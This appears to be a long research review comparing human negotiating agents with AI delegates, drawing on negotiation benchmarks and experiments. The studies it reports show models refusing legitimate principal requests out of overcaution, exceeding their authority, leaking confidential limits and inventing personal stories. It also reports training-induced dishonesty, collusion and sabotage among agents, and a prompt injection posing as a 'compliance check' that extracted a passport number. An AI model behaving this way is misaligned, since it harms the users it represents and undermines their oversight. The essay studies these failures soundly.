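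The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the goods and prices Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Agents would have little reason to protect their reputations in a market where clients can't tell good representation from bad even when they compare results side by side.

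The instructions people gave their negotiators mattered less than which model negotiated for them. Some employees asked for an aggressive negotiator, while one wanted his colleagues to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". Sellers who asked for aggression got about $6 more per item, but they had also named much higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for those prices, aggressive instructions had no detectable effect on what sellers got. Buyers who asked for aggression did not pay less either.

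This seems to differ from the licence-fee experiment, in which hawkish clients raised people's opening demands. Those clients, however, influenced how much the imaginary lawyers thought they should ask for, whereas the employees had already told Claude their prices. Telling an agent to be tough may have little effect if it already knows what figure to aim for. The employees also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have been selling different things from the rest.

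In a later Anthropic experiment, the book swap, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. After the real trading, Anthropic re-ran every market dozens of times, varying the models and instructions itself, and again found that the model made more difference than the instructions.

The swap also showed how much an agent's results depend on what it knows about its principal. After a five-minute chat about someone's reading, an agent ranked ten books, and its ranking agreed with the person's own on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. In the earlier market, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Human representatives without instructions tend to assume that their constituents want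 them to be tough, but neither market tested whether Claude does the same.

In the first market, one employee let her Claude agent spend up to $5 on a present for itself, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. A single purchase can't show whether Claude bargains differently for itself than for a user, but an experiment on how assertively it advocates could repeat the arrangement many times.

In the other episode, an agent arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog apologized for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. If imitating how people write can lead a model to invent a house move, it might also lead the model to talk like a proud or embarrassed negotiator. A delegate could then show signs of a social effect without caring what anyone thinks of it.

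### A shopkeeper with a demanding boss

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is an informal case of an AI agent under pressure from a superior. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a version of Claude, which they called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Claudius lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into giving discounts and selling some goods at a substantial loss. In the second phase, Anthropic gave it a "CEO", another Claude agent named Seymour Cash.

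Cash's role was to give Claudius "more pressure to perform". Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. In one message, Cash said that every financial decision needed its approval and that no price could leave a margin below 50 per cent. An agent with such a boss should become less generous to customers, according to Pruitt's account of human representatives.

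At first sight it did, since discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount cost only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its CEO.

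The company changed several other things in the same phase, including the model, the instructions and the software tools, and its employees were getting tired of pressing for bargains. The fall in discounts is therefore weak evidence that accountability makes a model tougher. Cash, the boss, also ran on the same model as Claudius, the agent, so it probably had the same weaknesses. Union members, by contrast, don't usually share their officer's reasons for giving way.

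Making Claudius follow a procedure was more effective. It had to look up a new product's price and delivery date before quoting either one. Prices rose and waits became longer, but the quotes were more realistic. A rule like this can work whether or not an agent tends to seek its boss's approval.

Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Researchers have found a similar concern for approval in human representatives, who often bargain hard to please the people they represent, such as union members. Claudius seems instead to have been soft on customers because they were the ones talking to it.

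### Helping the wrong person

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested whether models stay loyal to a principal while talking to someone else. Their benchmark contains 75 situations in which the model has a private briefing and another language model plays a person who wants to circumvent it. In one, the model represents the owner of a used car, who is asking $15,000. She would accept $12,000 but doesn't want the buyer to know that, or to know that she is keen to sell.

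An agent can fail the owner by naming the $12,000, giving in to an ultimatum, hinting that she is in a hurry, or writing an advertisement that gives her position away. Refusing a harmless request from her, such as summarizing her notes about the sale, also counts as a failure, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 of the situations under three sets of instructions, repeating each test five times. Nine models failed less than 20 per cent of the time, including DeepSeek-v3.1 (12.3 per cent), Llama-3.1-70B (19.2 per cent) and Claude Sonnet (19.5 per cent). GLM-4.6 failed 46 per cent of the time, GPT-5-mini 53.6 per cent, GPT-5 71.1 per cent and Qwen3.5-27B 75.3 per cent.

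The three worst models leaked secrets in only 3 per cent of conversations, compared with 12 per cent for the nine better ones. But they refused legitimate requests in 67 per cent of conversations, compared with 14 per cent for the others. A negotiator that behaved this way would usually keep a client's position secret, but would often refuse to give the client information they were entitled to see.

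Some of these refusals have no obvious parallel among human agents. Karim may be torn between Marta and Jonas, but he can tell which of them he represents, and models sometimes could not. Li and Shi wrote rules telling models to treat the other side as an untrustworthy stranger. With these rules, a model sometimes treated its own principal as the stranger, and it refused the principal's requests in 9 of 12 test conversations designed to detect this problem. When Li and Shi labelled each message as coming from the principal or from a third party, the number fell to 3.

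Models also fail in the opposite way, by giving in to the other side. Li and Shi attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of trained models to defer to whoever is speaking. That explanation fits what happened in Anthropic's shop, but Li and Shi's benchmark shows only that models give in and doesn't test why. No people took part as opponents, and a person might find ways to pressure a model that another model would not. Li works for Pine AI, a company that sells agents for handling users' disputes by phone, and so has an interest in the problem.

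### The same instructions, different models

Li and Shi's loyalty rules ask for much the same things as a careful client would. The agent should never reveal its principal's limit, should hold its stated position when the other side keeps pushing, and should keep any permission to make a concession in reserve. The rules had very different effects on different models. These are failure rates from a single run:

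| Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 11% | 9% |
| Claude Opus | 11% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44% | 76% |

The smaller differences may be due to chance. Gemini-2.5-flash, for example, failed about 17 per cent of the time in this run but averaged 5.5 per cent over five runs. The change in GPT-5-mini is less likely to be due to chance, because the rules clearly tended to make results worse across the three models that refused too much.

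People also respond differently to the same pressure, as Gelfand and Realo found with accountability, but a person's character is fairly stable. A model's behavior can change with the next release. Qwen3-32B was one of the nine better models, but Qwen3.5-27B, a later model from the same family, had the highest failure rate.

Li and Shi also quote Anthropic's account of a change between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The training of Opus 4.7 included practice in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this practice had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and left it out for Opus 4.8. The new version was more honest, but it was also easier to scam and got worse deals. Training a model to bargain hard seems to risk making it less honest, just as competitive constituents may make human negotiators less honest. A user who switches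 to the new version might not know that it negotiates differently.

Li and Shi see this as another case of a trade-off they consider unavoidable, in which every method either reduced leaks and increased refusals or did the reverse. That claim goes further than their evidence, because they retrained only small models and because the choice between honesty and good deals differs from the choice between leaking and refusing. An agent selling a car could summarize the owner's notes and still keep her minimum price private.

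### What it costs to reveal a limit

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) used American agency law to decide what a good AI delegate should do. Under that law, an agent should be loyal, stay within its authority, keep the principal's confidences, be candid and be diligent. Liu turned these five duties into checks that a computer can run on a negotiation's record.

The resulting benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 252 situations, including refunds, medical bills, rental deposits and private sales. Each situation is paired with seven approaches the other side might take, which makes 1,764 scenarios. The delegate is told its principal's limit, which offers it may accept freely and which it must ask about first. In a tenth of the scenarios, no acceptable deal exists and the delegate should walk away.

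Liu counted a negotiation as faithful if the delegate reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The tests covered 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are the results for seven of them, and for a simple program that Liu wrote to follow the rules carefully:

| Delegate | Faithful | Reached a deal | Revealed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
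| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 82% | 2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 71% | 78% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 40% | 70% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 18% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 8% | 34% | 74% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 44% | 80% |
| Careful program | 92% | 82% | 0% |

Models that made more deals also tended to be more faithful, but 48 per cent of all agreements involved at least one breach. A user who sees only that the delegate reached a deal would therefore often miss misconduct.

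Sixteen of the 17 models revealed the limit more often than they accepted a deal worse than the limit. The models mostly followed it as an instruction, but many did not keep it secret. The lawyers in Hinshaw and Alberts's survey often made the opposite mistake and withheld a fact they had to disclose.

Liu measured how much revealing a limit hurts the principal, on a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the principal's limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could get. If Marta, the principal, would accept €200 and Jonas would pay €260, a price of €242 would score 0.7. The careful program averaged 0.70. When Liu inserted one sentence revealing the limit into its messages, its average fell to zero.

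The drop was so large because Liu had programmed the other side to offer exactly the limit once it knew the figure, and never more. This is a worst case, since language models often failed to take advantage of an opponent's known limit in research Liu cites. Liu also added the sentence to messages from two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. In negotiations where the models would otherwise have kept the limit secret, and where they reached a deal with or without the sentence, adding it lowered their scores by about 0.3, which would be €18 for Marta's bicycle.

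This is consistent with Schelling's point that a buyer can gain by revealing a limit, because Schelling's buyer reveals a new limit that he has created in his own favour. A delegate that tells Jonas about Marta's €200 instead reveals her true limit, so Jonas knows exactly how little he can offer.

Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the most faithful of the models, confused the two in a dispute with an internet provider. The provider had offered a $140 credit. The delegate asked for $165 and threatened a formal complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. That was its client's real limit, and the provider agreed to that amount.

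The models also exceeded their authority. In 2 to 23 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model, they accepted an offer they should have asked the principal about or shared a protected document without permission. In 30 per cent of situations, the principal demanded better terms partway through. Of the agreements that models reached after such a change, 15 per cent fell short of the new limit, and most of those would have satisfied the old one. Marta could catch this error at ratification, whatever its cause, by refusing a price below her latest limit.

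### Pressure from the other side

Liu compared each of the other side's tactics with a cooperative approach to the same situation. False deadlines and invented legal limits made no detectable difference to how faithful the models were. Very low opening offers reduced the share of faithful negotiations by 7 percentage points, and stonewalling reduced it by 9.

In Mosterd and Rutte's experiment, by contrast, time pressure made human representatives more competitive and led to more impasses. The models may be less sensitive to deadlines, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Liu's deadlines were bluffs, and the supposedly final offer kept improving after the deadline passed.

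The most damaging tactic on average was prompt injection, in which the other side hides an instruction to the model inside an ordinary message. It reduced the share of faithful negotiations by 12 points. In one case, the other side used a fake "compliance check" to ask for the account holder's passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B supplied both. The tactic exploits a model's uncertainty about whose instructions to follow, not embarrassment or a wish to please constituents. The refusals that Li and Shi found involve the same uncertainty.

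Better instructions did not solve these problems for Qwen3.5-9B, the only model on which Liu tested remedies. A checklist of the agent's duties had no detectable effect. Software that blocked unauthorized acceptances prevented nearly all unauthorized deals, but it did nothing to stop the model from revealing secrets. Li and Shi's loyalty rules led to fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 per cent, and the share that ended in a faithful deal fell by 7 points. Hawkish instructions also led to more impasses among people, but the cause would be different if the model was refusing deals out of caution rather than holding out for a better price.

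Liu did not test the strongest commercial models, and ran the models tested with little or no step-by-step reasoning. The scores are therefore a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models make than to how often a current delegate would make them.

The two loyalty benchmarks also gave conflicting results for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. It had the highest failure rate in Li and Shi's test and belonged to a group that almost never leaked. In Liu's test it came fifth out of 17 and revealed its principal's limit in a third of negotiations. Liu's setup allowed only a fixed list of moves and turned off the model's reasoning, and either could have changed its behaviour. Calling a model "cautious" based on one benchmark can be misleading. Psychologists have a similar problem, since a person may be tough in one game and yielding in another.

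Neither benchmark tests accountability or advocacy. Liu, and Li and Shi, always gave the model a principal, so their results can't show whether it would have bargained differently for itself. Nor did they compare a principal who will judge the result with one who won't. Liu mentions another benchmark, TERMS-Bench, in which models negotiate only for themselves, but comparing its scores with Liu's couldn't separate the effect of having a principal from the effects of other differences between the tests.

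### The same result for different reasons

Even if the missing experiments were run and showed that models behave, on average, as people do, they would not show that models do so for the same reasons. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example, although its task involved no principals and no haggling.

The researchers used a game in which players look for food at one of nine locations. Locations further out offer larger rewards but carry a greater risk of a predator attack. Each player first played alone. Then two players chose locations separately, and the game sent both to the midpoint between their choices and divided the result equally. The researchers compared 764 people with 800 agents, all based on Llama-3.3-70B, which they had instructed to be cautious, neutral or bold.

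In both groups, partners moved closer together, with cautious players taking more risk than they had alone and bold players taking less. From these averages alone, one might conclude that the model had learned to compromise as people do.

Round by round, however, the agents behaved differently from people. People who were far from their partner tended to move closer, and the agents did so only about a fifth as strongly. People also moved in response to their partner's last move, while the agents showed no detectable response. The cautious partner conceded more among the agents, whereas the bold one did among people. Okada and colleagues estimate that the agents gave less weight than people did to their partner's earnings and were more likely to compromise when doing so increased their own.

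In an invented negotiation, Marta's delegate opens at €260 and Jonas offers €200. Each moves €10 at a time, and they meet at €230. The delegate may have been responding to Jonas's concessions, or it may have been lowering its price by €10 a round regardless of what he did. Nobody could tell which, because both strategies produce the same offers when Jonas concedes €10 every round.

Now suppose Jonas stays at €200. A delegate that reciprocates would drop to €250 and stop there because he hasn't moved. A delegate that follows a fixed schedule would continue down to €200, the least Marta will take. The two would get very different prices from a stubborn buyer, even though their records against cooperative buyers would be identical.

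The argument that lawyers who expect to meet again can safely cooperate also depends on reciprocity, because each has to respond to what the other does. Results from one model in one game can't show that AI delegates in general don't reciprocate. The instructions to be cautious or bold may also have made the agents more rigid.

Asking a model about its reasons may not help much. After each round, players divided the credit or blame. Both people and agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though the agents' bias was smaller. People who gave more weight to their partner's earnings showed less of this bias. Among the agents, that link disappeared once Okada and colleagues controlled for how far apart the partners were. What an agent said about responsibility therefore revealed little about how it would treat its partner. People can also describe their own behaviour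 inaccurately, as Song's students did.

Researchers can compare the causes of people's and models' behavior by changing the conditions and seeing whether both still respond alike. Suppose a delegate asks €250 for Marta's bicycle, but €265 when its instructions add that she will judge the result. That would match the behavior of accountable people, who tend to assume that their principals want toughness. Researchers could then tell the delegate that Marta would rather have a quick, friendly sale than a few more euros. If the delegate raised its price because it made the same assumption, it should now lower it. If it has only learned that negotiators who expect to be judged talk tough, it may keep asking for €265.

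## Whether findings about people can be applied to AI delegates

Estate agents on commission tend to sell their clients' houses too soon. To conclude that an AI delegate will do the same, we would have to know that the commission makes people hurry, that the delegate has a commission or something that works like one, and that buyers respond to a hurried AI as they would to a hurried person. Every finding about human agents needs the same kind of support before we can apply it to AI delegates.

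Researchers often don't know what causes an effect they find in people. In Gelfand and Realo's study, the students who were held accountable expected to write an essay, receive an evaluation and perhaps lose lottery tickets. The essay may have changed their behaviour by making them think about how their explanation of the deal would sound. If so, an AI delegate that must write its user a report might change its behaviour too, but it probably wouldn't if the students were responding to the risk of losing tickets.

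Many effects also depend on how the other side reacts. Responders in an ultimatum game may accept a harsh offer because they don't want to cost the agent money. Jonas can't hurt an AI delegate by refusing to buy Marta's bicycle, and he may feel less embarrassed about bluffing it than about bluffing Karim. There is little evidence on this. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) mentions an experiment by Chen and Huang in which people acting as retailers bargained with language models acting as suppliers. The models reproduced many of the patterns found between people, but they behaved stably only with outside guidance on the lowest profit to accept. If Jonas also uses an AI delegate, findings about how people treat agents may not apply at all.

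When one of these conditions fails, an AI delegate may still behave like a human agent, but the research on people gives us no reason to expect it.

### Habits without the motive

The best argument for applying the findings to AI delegates is that many of them don't depend on human motives. A limit of €270 keeps Marta's agent from selling to a buyer who will pay only €260, whether the agent is a person or an AI. Language models have also learned from a vast amount of text in which people haggle, threaten and apologize. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that in the initial stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in books and web pages. If negotiators who answer to a group usually talk tough in those texts, a model told that it answers to a group may talk tough too.

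However, language models resemble people more in some ways than in others. In the research that Liang and Xu review, models show many human biases in one-off decisions, often more strongly than human managers do. But Kirshner and colleagues found that models were more inclined than people to reach agreement in negotiations, which raised the total gains and may have made the division less equal.

The main argument against applying the findings to AI delegates is that a model has no fee, career or face to lose. Gilson and Mnookin's cooperative lawyer turns down a bribe to protect her future fees, but an AI delegate has no future fees to protect. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Noam Kolt's argument that, for this kind of reason, the rewards, penalties and oversight we use on human agents may not work on AI.

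This objection only partly holds, because training can produce the habit without the motive. After the initial stage, developers train a model on examples of preferred answers and then adjust it according to how people or other models grade its output. They could reward it for keeping a client's limit private and for correcting false statements. Anthropic has reportedly consulted law firms, probably to do this. People acquire habits like this too. Gilson and Mnookin doubted that lawyers who had cooperated all their lives would stop just because they were about to retire.

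But a habit and an incentive lead to different predictions. A lawyer who cooperates only to protect her fees should be more tempted by a larger bribe or a smaller chance of getting caught. The size of the bribe shouldn't matter to a delegate that cooperates from habit, which is an advantage. But the delegate may also keep its habit where it makes no sense, such as haggling for an hour over €2, and it could lose the habit in the next round of training. Incentives also still affect the developer, which has revenue and a reputation and decides which habits to train.

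### Agency law when the agent can't consent

Riedl and Desai explain that an agency relationship under American law requires two people to agree that one of them, the agent, will act for the other, the principal, and under her control. Software can't agree to anything. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise treats legal agency as one person's capacity to create legal relations between another person and third parties. It adds that principals who want to escape liability usually argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. If agency requires a consenting agent, Marta could argue that there was no agency relationship whenever she regretted a sale.

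That would be bad for her as well as for Jonas. Riedl and Desai point out that if principals could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones, nobody would want to deal with their agents.

But much of agency law depends on the principal's conduct rather than the agent's consent, and could apply to software with little change. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has authorized, including whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. An agent has ostensible authority if the principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably rely on the agent's authority. If Marta tells Jonas to settle the price with her delegate, he has good reason to think the delegate can do so. The law also doesn't always require both sides to agree, since it recognizes some agents whom the principal never appointed, such as someone who has to act in an emergency.

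The penalties are harder to apply to AI delegates. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a principal lets an agent spend up to $100 on sending a document, and the agent spends $150. The agent may have to pay the extra $50. A third party can also sue an agent who claimed more authority than the principal had given. A computer program has no money, so the law would have to make someone else pay.

The duty of loyalty raises a further problem, because a company stands between the user and the delegate. Suppose a user asks for an item under $500, and the delegate finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another. It buys the $450 one because its company has an arrangement with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user would get an item within budget and not know that anything was wrong. The companies that deploy models can usually give them hidden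 instructions. Under OpenAI's February 2025 rules for model behaviour, those instructions took priority over the user's.

Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from August 2026, notes that nothing requires these companies to disclose such conflicts of interest. It proposes imposing the duty of loyalty on the developers and deployers themselves, especially in fields such as finance and healthcare. This would largely solve the problem of consent, because a company can accept a duty and be held liable for breaking it.

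The duties can also serve as a standard for software that never accepted them, as in Liu's benchmark. But *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* reports candour separately from its main score, so a delegate could misreport Jonas's offer to Marta and still count as faithful.

### Who would lose if a delegate misbehaved

A lawyer's reputation encourages cooperation because she loses something if she misbehaves and because opposing lawyers can find out. For an AI delegate, any replacement for reputation has to put the loss on someone who can change the delegate's behaviour, and the other side has to know about it.

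If a model gets a bad reputation, its provider loses customers. The provider has more at stake than any single lawyer, since one bad habit discredits every copy of the model. A model's reputation should also spread faster, because thousands of people may bargain with the same model in a day, while few opponents in a large city can vouch for any one lawyer. But Jonas can rely on the model's reputation only if he knows which model and version he is facing, and he can't see whether Marta has told it to bluff. The people who pay for the model may also want it to be ruthless. Its provider has a commercial reason to protect people like Jonas only if they are potential customers too, or if users get better deals when the other side trusts their delegates.

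Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, are more pessimistic. They write that a politician can examine a human adviser's record and affiliations, but a model's faults come from its training data and can't be corrected through reputational incentives. This claim is part of their theoretical framework, not a result of their experiment, which tested how well six models could reconstruct the official reasons for 15 Romanian legislative changes. They are right that a model won't correct itself to protect its reputation, but its provider can retrain it. They also observe that models' biases change from version to version. This is a more serious problem, because a good record may belong to a version that is no longer in use.

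Legal liability would put the loss on the provider directly, though users would probably pay some of it through higher prices. Jonas could know about the law in advance without observing the delegate, but he would still need to identify the company responsible and prove what went wrong. That is feasible if the delegate told him the frame had never been damaged, but much harder if it was merely less open than it could have been. The same difficulty of proof is why Able and Baker couldn't write a contract requiring each other to cooperate.

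The responsible company may be difficult to identify, because one firm often trains the model and another builds the delegate. Anthropic's *Claude for commerce*, which offers sample code for shopping agents, states that businesses own what they build from it and that Anthropic doesn't maintain it. That statement covers the code but doesn't settle who would pay for a bad deal. Riedl and Desai think courts might hold developers liable if they hide that an agent is an AI or whom it works for. They also expect good industry practice to offer some protection in court, citing eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year fighting counterfeits and won a lawsuit brought by Tiffany. A provider could then reduce its liability by adopting sensible safeguards, even if they sometimes failed.

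Online payment systems already cover some mistakes. If a delegate buys the wrong thing, the user's bank can often reverse the payment. The seller then loses the sale despite having done nothing wrong. Riedl and Desai note that these systems provide less protection while an agent is still negotiating, before anyone has to prove their identity or ability to pay. Restaurants have this problem with bots that book tables to resell them, because if nobody turns up, the restaurant has no guarantor to pursue.

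Certification would work somewhat like a lawyer's licence. An independent body would test a delegate and withdraw its certificate if it misbehaved, and the provider would then lose business. Jonas could check the certificate before he started to bargain, but he would have to trust the certifier, which may depend on fees from the companies it tests. A test of one version with one set of instructions also might not predict how the next version would behave with Marta's instructions.

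A verifiable mandate is a record, signed by the principal, of what a delegate may do. It could work like a power of attorney, to which Colliander compares Anthropic's idea. If Marta's mandate covers a price of €230, Jonas can rely on a sale at that price, and Marta bears the loss if she set the terms carelessly. If the mandate doesn't cover that price, he can see that he needs her approval. The mandate shouldn't show him her lowest price, so it would have to confirm only whether a particular offer is within the delegate's authority. It also wouldn't prove that Marta was committed to its limits, because she could sign a new one in seconds.

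Logs could show afterwards whether a delegate lied or exceeded its mandate, so that whoever was responsible bore the loss. Jonas can't see Marta's log while he is bargaining, and she shouldn't let him, since it contains her reservation value. But the log could still benefit him if he knew that an arbitrator could inspect it in a dispute.

No human agent produces such complete records so easily, but somebody still has to read them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, calculated that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to trade at a scale and speed that people can't oversee directly. Another model could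 read the records, but Lucau and Voicu warn that models with similar training may overlook the same faults.

### Judging delegates by economic theory

All of this assumes that human agents are the right comparison. Liang and Xu argue that models should be judged by whether they advance their principals' economic interests, not by whether they bargain like people, and that economic theory can provide the standard.

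Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller. The two sides had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, but only the buyer knew how strong demand for the goods was. Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its strategy, given what it believes, and each side updates its beliefs sensibly when it sees the other's offers. They used the equilibrium to calculate how soon the two sides should agree and how they should divide the gains.

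The models agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and, ignoring the cost of delay, achieved 95.4 per cent of the possible gains. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. When Liang and Xu included the cost of delay, they found that the extra rounds wasted 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gains, depending on how patient the two sides were. If each extra round took a tenth of what was left of Marta and Jonas's €60, for example, agreeing in the third round instead of the first would leave them €48.60 to share.

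In the weakest group of models, 19.2 per cent of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6 per cent in the middle group and none in the strongest. A user of a weak model could prevent most of these losses with a program that checks whether each deal is profitable, which requires no knowledge of human psychology.

A stronger model got a larger share of the gains than a weaker one from the same provider, but this advantage didn't hold across providers. When Alibaba's strongest Qwen model sold to other providers' models, it kept 27 per cent of the gains, while Google's strongest model kept 48 per cent. Providers could therefore gain or lose a reputation for how well their models bargain, but a seller wouldn't want buyers to know that its delegate gives in easily.

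An instruction about patience had the largest influence on how the two sides divided the gains. In bargaining theory, the side that loses less by waiting gets a better deal. A human principal who hates waiting would find it hard to bargain as if she didn't mind, but she can tell a delegate to do so. Such instructions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that Liang and Xu's design could explain, though that figure depends on which levels of patience they chose to compare. Both sides in the study also knew how patient the other was, whereas Jonas can't see Marta's instructions and has little reason to believe a delegate that claims it can wait for ever.

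Economic theory is a better standard than human behaviour for deciding whether a delegate got its principal a good deal, at least when we can write down what the principal wants. Liang and Xu gave the models exact formulas for profit, but Marta may be unable to say how much she would miss her bicycle. This standard also wouldn't penalize a delegate for getting a good price by lying.

The equilibrium isn't always the best guide to bargaining with people, either. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who expects the responder to care only about money should offer almost nothing, but people often refuse such offers. If Jonas bargains for himself, Marta's delegate has to account for how people like Jonas behave. Research on human negotiators is therefore still useful even if the delegate is nothing like them.

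### The same model on both sides

If Karim represented both Marta and Jonas, he would know both of their limits and would have to favour one of them. In Anthropic's trial market, Claude represented everyone. Unlike Karim, a model can represent both sides without sharing information between their conversations. But users can't easily check whether it does share information, and the provider has access to both sides' information unless something prevents it.

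The two sides also have the same habits, so if a model tends to give way when someone mentions a competing offer, both sides have that weakness. This doesn't guarantee even splits, because a model can favour buyers without being told to. When Liang and Xu had models bargain with copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Qwen. The buyer's private information could justify some inequality, but it can't explain why the averages differed, because all the models faced the same conditions.

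Delegates that are exact copies of each other might find it easier to cooperate than people do. In Marta and Jonas's dilemma over candour, each side earns more by bluffing, whatever the other does. But if both delegates are copies that are certain to make the same decision, the only possible results are €40 each if both are candid and €30 each if both bluff, so they should be candid. This argument fails if the copies can decide differently, and Marta can make them differ by telling hers to bluff.

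Experiments don't suggest that copies of the same model cooperate reliably. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. The agents worked well together when one could use another as a tool, with a clear request and answer. They had more trouble treating each other as long-term peers with their own goals, which is closer to what negotiators have to do. Collusion would be a particular danger in negotiation, because two delegates could settle too easily at their users' expense.

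### Following wishes or judging interests

The job that a developer gives its delegate also affects which human findings are relevant. Political theorists use "delegate" more narrowly than we have so far, to mean a representative who does what constituents want. A trustee does what he or she judges best for them. Edmund Burke defended trustees in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol. He argued that a representative owes you his judgement, and "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

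Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, gave language models both jobs. They created profiles of 100 imaginary Americans and asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, about various policies. In the delegate role, a model predicted how each person would vote. In the trustee role, it estimated how much each person would benefit from a yes or a no, in the short and the long term. In one version, the researchers then calculated

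total benefit = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit

and chose the vote with the higher total. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of the short term.

An AI delegate could use the same method to decide whether to sell Marta's bicycle today. Suppose Marta supplies no numbers, and a model scores selling at 60 for the short term and 50 for the long term, and waiting for another buyer at 40 and 80. If α is 0.7, selling scores higher, 57 to 52. If α is 0.3, waiting scores higher, 68 to 53.

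On issues where experts disagree, the models voted more in line with their own opinions when they acted as trustees than when they acted as delegates. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default view for 57 per cent of the imaginary voters when it acted as a delegate, and 72 per cent when it acted as a trustee that cared mostly about the long term. For GPT-4o, the figure rose from 63 to 83 per cent. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

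Trustees also moved towards the experts on issues where experts largely agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 per cent to almost 100 per cent. But the models already agreed with the experts on all these issues, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees were using good judgement or just following their own opinions again. It also used older models and imaginary voters, and involved no bargaining.

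A trustee might overrule a limit that Marta had good reasons to set. A delegate in the narrow sense has to work out what Marta wants, so it could make the same mistake as human representatives who assume their constituents want toughness. It may also copy her weaknesses. In research by Imas and colleagues that Liang and Xu cite, the results of delegated negotiations reflected and amplified differences between the people who wrote the instructions. But in Anthropic's markets, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions, so how far a user's style carries over probably depends on the setting.

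Politicians have to choose between these roles because they can't consult thousands of voters about every amendment. An AI delegate can usually ask its user, so it only has to choose between following her instructions and using its own judgement when she can't answer before the other side leaves.
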